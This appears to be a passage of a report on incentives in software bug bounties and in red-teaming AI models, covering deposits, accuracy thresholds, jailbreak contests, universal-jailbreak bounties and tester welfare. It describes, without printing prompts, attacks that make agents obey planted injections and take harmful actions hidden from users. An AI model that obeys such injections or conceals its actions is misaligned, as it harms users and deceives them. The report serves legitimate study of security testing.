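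According to the posts, the top 10% of hunters by reputation found 80% of the valid flaws, although this is partly circular because hunters gain reputation by finding valid flaws. A different 10% sent half of the invalid reports. In programmes open only to invited hunters with high reputations, 85% of reports were accurate, compared with 53% in public programmes. But excluding the bottom half of hunters would remove only about 60% of the invalid reports, because the rest came from people with better records.

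### How the threshold works now

HackerOne calls its measure of a hunter's recent accuracy *signal*. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, each programme can require a minimum signal between −1 and 7, calculated over the past 365 days. The long-standing default is 0, and HackerOne suggests 1 for new programmes or teams that want fewer reports.

The way reviewers label a hunter's rejected reports can decide whether the hunter's signal is high enough to pass. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the score as 7 points for a flaw that the company fixes, 0 for an "informative" report, −5 for one that is "Not Applicable" and −10 for spam. If signal is the average number of points per report, as its maximum of 7 suggests, a hunter needs 50% of their reports to be valid to reach a signal of 1 when the rest are labelled "Not Applicable", but only about 14% when the rest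 are labelled "informative".

Reviewers may also favor hunters with good reputations. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports on HackerOne that described much the same flaw but got different results. The hunter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs and the hunter with the lower reputation in 25%, while in the other 15% their reputations were equal. They also trained an AI model to judge reports from their text. Among reports that the model classified as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from hunters with high reputations and 31% of those from hunters with low ones.

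This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because experienced hunters may demonstrate a flaw better in ways that a comparison of texts doesn't show, and the same flaw can matter on one website and be harmless on another. In one of the pairs, the two reports concerned different companies. But an accuracy threshold would magnify even a small bias, because each lenient decision makes it easier for the hunter to pass next time.

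### The argument over charging

In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed that people who report flaws should pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues objected that this would stop many hunters from reporting, and said nobody had put it into practice. A charge of $50 per report would eliminate the honest beginner's expected gain in the earlier three-person example.

The idea returned when AI made reports easy to write. Cohen, who proposed a $100 deposit, admits that it violates the traditional ethos of bug bounties and would have been unthinkable a few years ago. If refunding deposits for honest mistakes caused too many arguments about which mistakes were honest, he would replace the deposit with a fee that the programme could choose to refund.

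When Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026, he considered charging people to submit reports but decided that dropping the rewards was better. Taking money from people in many countries is complicated, and a project that does so has to handle refunds, complaints and payments reversed through banks. A fee would also deter some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out charging later.

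A company with a billing department could handle deposits more easily than a small volunteer project. The more serious objection is that a deposit could deter people with real reports, and this depends on whether the programme pays rewards. Someone who expects $1,000 may be willing to risk $100, but an unpaid volunteer would be risking $100 just to help the project. A deposit would therefore suit curl even less now that it pays nothing for reports.

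Cohen points out that charging also creates an opportunity for fraud. Scammers could set up a bounty for a fake project full of security holes, keep the submission payments, and refuse to pay any rewards. At $100 each, 200 reports would bring in $20,000. A deposit would also slightly increase an honest programme's incentive to reject a valid report, from the $1,000 it already saves on the reward to $1,100.

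A reader of Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The programme would then no longer gain a deposit by rejecting a report, though it would still save the reward. Hunters would have the same reason to check their findings, because they would lose the same amount. But the programme would give up money that could have paid for triage.

### Platforms that take deposits

Some platforms already require deposits, mainly for bounties on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires a deposit of 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency) with every submission. Sherlock advertises "submission stakes" as a way to discourage spam. On Cantina, the creator of each bounty decides whether to require a deposit and how large it should be. Its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example.

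Cantina returns the deposit for valid reports and for honest mistakes. According to its table of outcomes, hunters lose it for spam, low-effort AI reports, repeated abuse or greatly exaggerating the severity of a flaw. This is close to what Cohen wanted, and it should keep beginners who are careful but often wrong. But honest hunters have little financial reason to check their findings more thoroughly, since they get the deposit back after an ordinary mistake. The deduction in Laszka and colleagues' model works because it applies to every invalid report. A programme therefore has to choose between sparing beginners the cost of their mistakes and charging them so that they check more carefully.

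Cantina's refund rules also require judgement. Hunters and companies often disagree about how severe a flaw is, and a hunter who argues for a higher rating now risks being accused of exaggerating.

Deposits probably caught on first among smart-contract bug hunters because they usually have a crypto wallet already. Cantina now also accepts deposits through the payment company Stripe. It warns that its staff have to recover cryptocurrency by hand when people send it over the wrong network, so Stenberg's worry about extra work was reasonable.

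None of these platforms appears to have published figures comparing reports before and after it introduced deposits. A useful comparison would count valid reports from first-time hunters as well as spam, because a fall in spam alone would not show how many good newcomers had stayed away.

### Rules about payment and proof

An accuracy rule can also limit who gets paid without restricting who may submit. Sherlock used one in its audit contests, in which many people examine the same smart contract at once. According to a reader of Cohen's post, it required at least two valid bugs and more than 20% valid submissions. Sherlock has since replaced these contests with Audit Engine. CodeHawks, another contest platform, disqualifies anyone if more than 85% of their findings in a competition are invalid (*What is a finding?*), so someone with one valid finding and six invalid ones would not be paid.

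These thresholds are much lower than the 50% that a signal of 1 can require, but as the earlier table shows, they are still hard to meet for people who submit whatever an unreliable tool produces. Because Sherlock requires two valid bugs, someone who finds one very serious flaw and reports nothing else earns nothing, despite a perfect hit rate. They would therefore have a reason to add a few doubtful reports in the hope that one is valid.

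GitHub instead raised its standard of proof in 2026. It now wants a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and treats a report that only says a flaw "could lead to" harm as incomplete. Hunters may use AI but must check its output before submitting. If a report falls into a category GitHub has listed as ineligible, GitHub closes it as "Not Applicable", which can lower the hunter's signal on HackerOne. Findings that lead to a fix but pose little risk now earn branded merchandise instead of money.

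Apple similarly asks for a working exploit or a reliable demonstration, and tells people to avoid long AI-written descriptions.

Requiring a demonstration should burden people with false reports more than people with real ones, because nobody can honestly demonstrate a flaw that does not exist. The requirement works less well if AI can fake a demonstration. The reader who described Sherlock's criteria took part in a contest where judges read hundreds of reports and accepted only a few. In his experience, chatbots tend to produce simulations that are hard to follow and hard to disprove. Nextcloud required screenshots as proof and still suspended its bounty. Demonstrations protect much better against false reports if an engineer can run them in a minute instead of having to read them.

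GitHub has not published figures on what followed. It told bug hunters who already do good work to expect no change except faster replies, and told newcomers to read the rules and put effort into a working demonstration.

### A skilled newcomer with no record

Newcomers are hard to judge because experts and mass submitters look the same before they have reported anything. Suppose 60% of a new expert's reports are valid, compared with 1% of a mass submitter's.

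| Rule | Skilled newcomer | Mass submitter |
|---|---|---|
| $20 fee for each report | Pays $20 | Pays $20 |
| $100 deposit, lost on every invalid report | Loses $40 a report on average | Loses $99 a report on average |
| Three trial reports, then a pause if none is valid | 6% chance of a pause | 97% chance of a pause |
| No payment without two valid reports | 35% chance of earning nothing from three reports | Over 99.9% chance of earning nothing from three reports |
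| Entry only after earning $20,000 | Excluded at first | Excluded |

HackerOne gives trial reports to hunters who do not meet a programme's signal requirement. Each hunter has three to use across all such programmes, and one valid report restores all three. A hunter who uses them up must wait 90 days for more, unless a report they have already sent turns out to be valid. A newcomer who finds several flaws in a week may have to wait for an engineer to read the first three before reporting the rest.

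A strict threshold without trial reports would be much harsher. After five reports, 32% of hunters with a true hit rate of 60% would have fewer than half of them accepted as valid through bad luck.

The last row of the table describes GitHub's invitation-only VIP programme. GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* sets the minimum at $20,000 in earnings and two reports in the last two years, though meeting it does not guarantee an invitation. Newcomers can qualify through the public programme, so the rule delays skilled people but does not permanently exclude them.

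Some programmes exempt newcomers. Node.js requires a signal of at least 1 but lets people with no record report as usual. This helps skilled newcomers, but also anyone who abandons a bad record and opens a new account. Trial reports limit the damage from each account, but may not stop someone who can open many. At a $1,000 reward and a cost of $1 a report, a mass submitter expects to gain $27 from three reports, so a new account is worth opening if it takes less than $27 of effort. Stenberg wanted a minimum account age for curl, which would make new accounts less useful but also make skilled newcomers wait.

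A deposit avoids this problem because it costs the same for new and old accounts. But it requires cash, which a skilled student with $30 in the bank may find harder to provide than a good record.

A programme could also require deposits only until someone has a record of valid reports. If it returned the deposit for each valid report and stopped requiring deposits after the second valid report, the skilled newcomer would lose about $130 on average before qualifying. The mass submitter would lose about $19,800.

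## Red-teamers of AI systems: prizes, invitations and legal risk

Bug bounties need deposits and accuracy rules mainly because engineers have to read every report. Red-team contests need them less because software can judge most attempts. The burden of failed attempts falls mostly on the red-teamers, who usually earn nothing for those hours. Depending on the programme, they may also have to keep their work secret, risk losing an account or see disturbing material.

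### Flat pay, prizes, invitations and volunteers

Developers have recruited people to attack their models in four ways, which differ in who pays for failed attempts.

| | What a failed attempt costs the red-teamer | What success pays | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdwork on flat pay | Nothing, since the time is paid | The same as failure | People who want the work at that rate |
| Open contest | Unpaid time | Prizes, mostly for the highest scores | Anyone who signs up |
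| Invitation-only bounty | Unpaid time, under a secrecy agreement | Up to $35,000 or $50,000 | Applicants the developer accepts |
| Unpaid testing | Unpaid time | Enjoyment, learning or recognition | Anyone curious enough |

Anthropic paid red-teamers a flat rate in an early project. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, to try to make a chatbot behave badly. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt, whether or not they succeeded.

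Some workers reused one template with small changes, which let them finish more conversations an hour without thinking about whether the attacks were useful. Raters on flat pay have the same incentive to guess. Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that did not appear in any of the workers' 38,961 attempts.

Contests pay much less per attempt. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest in which more than 2,800 people tried to make language models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The prizes were worth $37,500, or about 6 cents per attempt.

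Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run public contests on its website, the Arena, since September 2024. In its Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the prizes. In late 2025 Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which tested whether agents obey instructions an attacker has planted in material they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

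Anthropic has also tried unpaid volunteers. In February 2025 it opened a week-long public demonstration in which people could try to get a Claude model to answer eight forbidden questions (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The model was protected by classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful questions and answers. Anthropic announced prizes two days after the demonstration opened.

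| | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money | Prize money per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | About 78,000 | $37,500 | $13 |
| Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 | 13,960 | Over 800,000 | Four entrants passed all eight levels | $55,000 | $4 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 | $86 |
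| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 | $86 |

The success rates are not comparable between contests, because the targets and the definitions of success were so different.

### A few people make most of the attempts

In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the top 50 of 464 contestants made about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks.

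Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. But if the same 50 people made 88% of both the attempts and the successes, their success rate was about 3%, the same as everyone else's. They would have succeeded about 150 times each, compared with two or three times for the others, because they made about 60 times as many attempts.

This calculation could be inaccurate because the 50 most active people may not all be among the 50 most successful, and because strong contestants may have chosen harder targets, which would lower their hit rate.

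Skill is easier to see in the kind of attack people found. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of the groups a single contestant had produced every attack. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Counting successes gives an attack like this no more weight than one that works once on a weak model, although the developer learns far more from the attack that works widely.

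Anthropic's demonstration shows a similar concentration. Only 339 of the 13,960 users (2.4%) got past at least one question, but they made more than a third of all attempts. One of the four successful entrants, Valen Tagliabue, was also among the winners of HackAPrompt two years earlier. This is only one case, but it suggests that some people's skill carries over from one contest to another.

If everyone outside the top 50 had stayed away from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers would have lost only about 12% of the successes. But an organiser can't easily tell in advance who the top 50 will be. The best performer on the original Arena, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

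### Harder targets and larger prizes

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to red-team leading models has shrunk. In the first contest, clever contestants could usually defeat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Developers have since made their models more robust. The targets are now agents that browse the web or write code, and setting up a test takes much more technical expertise. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, and Fredrikson said the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep members engaged.

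The number of contestants fell from almost 2,000 in the first 2025 contest to 464 in the second. The prize pool fell by about the same proportion, so the average prize money per participant was $86 in both. This would happen if people kept joining until the average winnings no longer made taking part worthwhile. It may also be a coincidence, since the average was far lower in HackAPrompt and Anthropic's demonstration. The later contest was also shorter and covered fewer kinds of attack.

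Gray Swan held more rounds in 2026, the last in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October it opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. At $86 per person, that sum would attract about 3,500 people. A much smaller turnout would support Fredrikson's view that difficulty is now the main obstacle.

Gray Swan has also tried to make it easier to start. The new Arena has challenges for beginners and certificates people can use to show their skills. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan also runs *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, and promises participants a public record that helps them get hired for paid security work. The record may be worth more than the prizes to people who want such work.

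Nobody appears to have published a study that varies the pay or the cost of taking part in a red-teaming pool and measures who joins or leaves. Anthropic's demonstration came closest, because Anthropic added prizes partway through. All four successful entrants finished on the sixth or seventh day, after the prizes were announced, but by then they had also had more time to practise. Anthropic did not publish separate figures for the days before and after the announcement, so we can't tell whether the money attracted more skilled people, made the existing ones work longer or changed nothing.

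HackAPrompt provides some evidence that incentives affect which models people attack. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected most contestants to choose GPT-3, which was the default and had weaker defences than ChatGPT, but it received only 10% of the prompts tried on the contest's website. They attribute this to the rules, which doubled the score for defeating ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for a third model, Flan. However, the contest had no comparison group without these bonuses, and some contestants said they chose Flan because it was easier to fool.

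### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer now

Anthropic and OpenAI run ongoing, invitation-only bounties for *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden questions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | Answers to a set of biological-safety questions |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
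| Top reward | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Smaller rewards | On a sliding scale, at Anthropic's discretion | For partial success, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Secrecy agreement | Required | Required |

Google excludes jailbreaks from its public AI bounty, but Google DeepMind has helped to fund Gray Swan's contests.

OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. In the announcement, it did not report how many people had tested the model at the old rate or whether anyone had won. If OpenAI published the number and experience of its applicants before and after July, outsiders could study the effect of the increase as Wang and colleagues studied Google's higher rewards for software flaws.

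Even $50,000 is well below the maximum of $172,000 that OpenAI now pays for exceptional critical flaws in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). People who can do both kinds of work may prefer to look for software flaws, though their choice would also depend on how likely they are to find one.

Anthropic says it limits participation in its bug bounty program so that it can respond to submissions quickly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). This should help keep good testers, since slow replies are among bug hunters' main complaints. Invitations also limit how many people see the forbidden questions and practise getting answers to them.

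The developer may invite the wrong people. OpenAI's application form asks for a name, an affiliation and experience. The Melbourne lawyer might have looked like a weak candidate before building a record in the Arena. A developer can find such people through an open contest and then invite them to private work. Gray Swan already does this, with vetted testers who sign secrecy agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

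Anthropic has published the results of one invitation-only bounty, which it ran before the February 2025 demonstration. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one, and none succeeded.

That the bounty found no universal jailbreak is only limited reassurance. Even if one in a hundred testers like these could find one, a group of 183 would include no such person 16% of the time. In the open demonstration, people spent over 10,000 hours and found one method that Anthropic considered clearly universal. At that rate, 3,000 hours of testing would find none about three times out of four. The questions also differed, with ten in the bounty and eight in the demonstration. The two results therefore don't show whether the invited testers were better or worse than the public.

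### Who can afford an all-or-nothing prize

The 183 invited testers spent an average of about 16 hours each, and none won the prize. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid some of its crowdworkers in 2022, those hours would have cost the company about $60,000. Because it offered a prize instead of wages, the testers worked unpaid, which some people can afford to do more easily than others.

Suppose a red-teamer has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 60 hours, for a reward of $35,000. The expected reward is $1,750, which is more than the $1,500 they could earn in 60 hours of ordinary work at $25 an hour, but they have a 95% chance of earning nothing.

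How much this matters depends on their savings. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Under that assumption, someone with savings of W values a chance p of winning R as highly as a certain payment of

W × ((1 + R/W)^p − 1)

| Savings | Value of a 5% chance of $35,000 | Value of a 50% chance of $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $550 | $1,520 |
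| $200,000 | $1,620 | $1,740 |

A chance at either prize has an expected value of $1,750. The person with $200,000 prefers either chance to the $1,500 job. The person with $5,000 is just as skilled, but would turn down the chance at the large prize and narrowly accept the chance at the smaller one. They would need a 13% chance of winning the large prize to find it worthwhile, while the wealthier person needs less than 5%.

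An all-or-nothing prize keeps out people with almost no chance of success, as contingent rewards generally do, but it also keeps out skilled people who can't afford to work for nothing. A salaried security engineer can spend weekends on a bounty more easily than a freelancer with rent to pay.

Prizes for partial success reduce this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The current programmes may also pay for partial success, but the amounts are at the developer's discretion, so an applicant with little money can't count on them. Entrants couldn't count on such payments in Anthropic's demonstration either, where $25,000 of the $55,000 went to two entrants who had not qualified for a prize under the published rules.

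Partial rewards may also stop people from giving up. Nobody solved the last of HackAPrompt's ten challenges, and contestants made relatively few attempts at it. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest that contestants became frustrated because gradual progress was so hard.

### How judging rules define skill

The organisers of a red-team contest have to decide what counts as a success, and their decision partly determines who looks skilled. A bug hunter's report, by contrast, is valid if the flaw exists.

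The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project rated their own success. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three other people to review 1,000 of the attacks, agreement was poor to fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the reviewers' ratings to yes or no raised the score to only 0.55. A bonus for success would therefore have depended heavily on who judged the attacks.

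Later contests defined a successful attack more strictly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also checked whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in a small percentage of attempts, but only 24% of those attempts passed both checks. A contestant who was good at causing harmful actions but bad at hiding them would have scored poorly, although a company would also care about an attack that deleted its files without hiding it.

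A contest that counts a single success can't distinguish a reliable attack from one that rarely works. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack only once, and when they later repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. By contrast, OpenAI's bounty for safety problems in its agents rewards reliability over persistence by requiring an attack to work at least half the time.

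Scoring rules can also favour people with more free time. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge awarded prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to defeat a model. New tasks appeared every week, so someone who could start at once had an advantage over someone with a job. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest that gave bonus points for speed and for solving levels that few teams had solved. The second bonus encourages contestants to try where others have failed, and a success there adds more to the pool's coverage than another easy one.

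Contestants can at least read such rules before they enter. In the private bounties, much depends on the developer's judgement. Anthropic decides by its own criteria how much harmful information a jailbreak has to reveal to qualify. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, complains that nobody outside OpenAI can see what its safety bounty has accepted or why. The essay suggests that the company might interpret the rules narrowly to save money, but offers no evidence that it has. That suspicion alone could deter people who have other ways to use their time.

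Appeals can make strict automatic judging more acceptable. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, an AI system judged each submission first, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Anthropic found that its automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions in the demonstration, and 10% of those on one question. Most people ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the work of two users who reached the last question.

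### Losing an account or facing a lawsuit

People who test a model without an invitation can lose their accounts, because developers may struggle to tell their prompts from those of someone who wants to cause harm. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers. One is a legal safe harbour like those in many bug bounties. The other is a *technical safe harbour*, a promise not to close the researchers' accounts. Neither would cover people who break the law or ignore the rules for reporting flaws, so developers could still act against misuse.

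The threat of account suspension deters honest professionals far more than people who expect to lose accounts and open new ones. Suppose a tester has a 2% chance of losing their account. The expected cost is $100 for a consultant who would lose $5,000 of work without the account, but only 40 cents for someone who can replace it for $20.

Legal risk probably has a similar effect. A researcher at a large company or university can ask its lawyers for advice, while an independent tester has to pay for a lawyer or guess. People with savings or a professional licence also have more to lose. No survey of red-teamers seems to have measured how many stay away for these reasons.

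Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that companies not decide at their "sole discretion" who acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both did so at the time, and Anthropic's 2026 rules for reporting software flaws still reserve that decision for the company. People who expect to find something embarrassing have the least reason to rely on a promise that the company can withdraw after seeing the results.

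Official programmes avoid some of these risks. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a separate version of its model for authorised testing. Gray Swan's contestants attack models through the Arena's website, in simulated environments that the company monitors. Gray Swan requires a person to supervise each agent under test and bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

But these programmes cover only what their organisers want to test. Both jailbreak bounties concern biological threats, for example, so a researcher who wants to study how a chatbot treats different ethnic groups can't use them. A safe harbour for all good-faith research would help that researcher more than a larger prize.

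### What secrecy costs

Anthropic lets testers say publicly that they take part in its jailbreak bounty. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, the details of the safeguards or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since a working method for getting information about biological weapons could help the wrong people. But it hurts some testers much more than others. A contractor who only wants the money loses little. An academic needs publications, and might value one paper more than a small chance of $35,000. A newcomer loses the chance to show future employers what they can do.

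Secrecy also makes it harder for others to become skilled. Most of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they had learned from published reports. If the best jailbreaks stay private, beginners have fewer examples to study, and when a pool depends on a few experts, those experts will be harder to replace.

The public contests are more open. Anthropic named the successful entrants in its demonstration, and Gray Swan displays contestants' scores on leaderboards. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on one openly available model but on none of the closed commercial ones. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with two government institutes. Contestants can therefore earn public recognition without the most dangerous attacks being released to everyone.

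### The strain of succeeding

Red-teamers see much of the same disturbing material as content moderators, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers also help create it. They may play a role in a conversation, lead the model towards harmful output, record in detail what it wrote and start again.

*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about having made the model produce harmful material. The effects could last long after the work ended, and included poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a sense of having violated their own values.

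Suppose testers earn a flat $160 a day, and each would pay $20 to avoid the distress caused by a successful attack. Net of that distress, a novice who succeeds once a day gains $140 and an expert who succeeds seven times gains $20. The expert is more likely to leave, even if both could earn the same elsewhere. A reward for each success would make up for the distress but also encourage testers to expose themselves to more of it.

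Ganguli and colleagues report that their red-teamers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. The researchers had warned them in advance and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. The people who later reviewed the attacks could preview a conversation and skip it, and they had a group chat with each other and the researchers. These inexpensive measures may have helped.

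But people who disliked the work could also leave. Ganguli and colleagues sent the reviewers an optional well-being survey after ten tasks, so it missed anyone who had quit earlier. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. A developer could learn more by asking people why they left and checking whether they had been among its most successful attackers.
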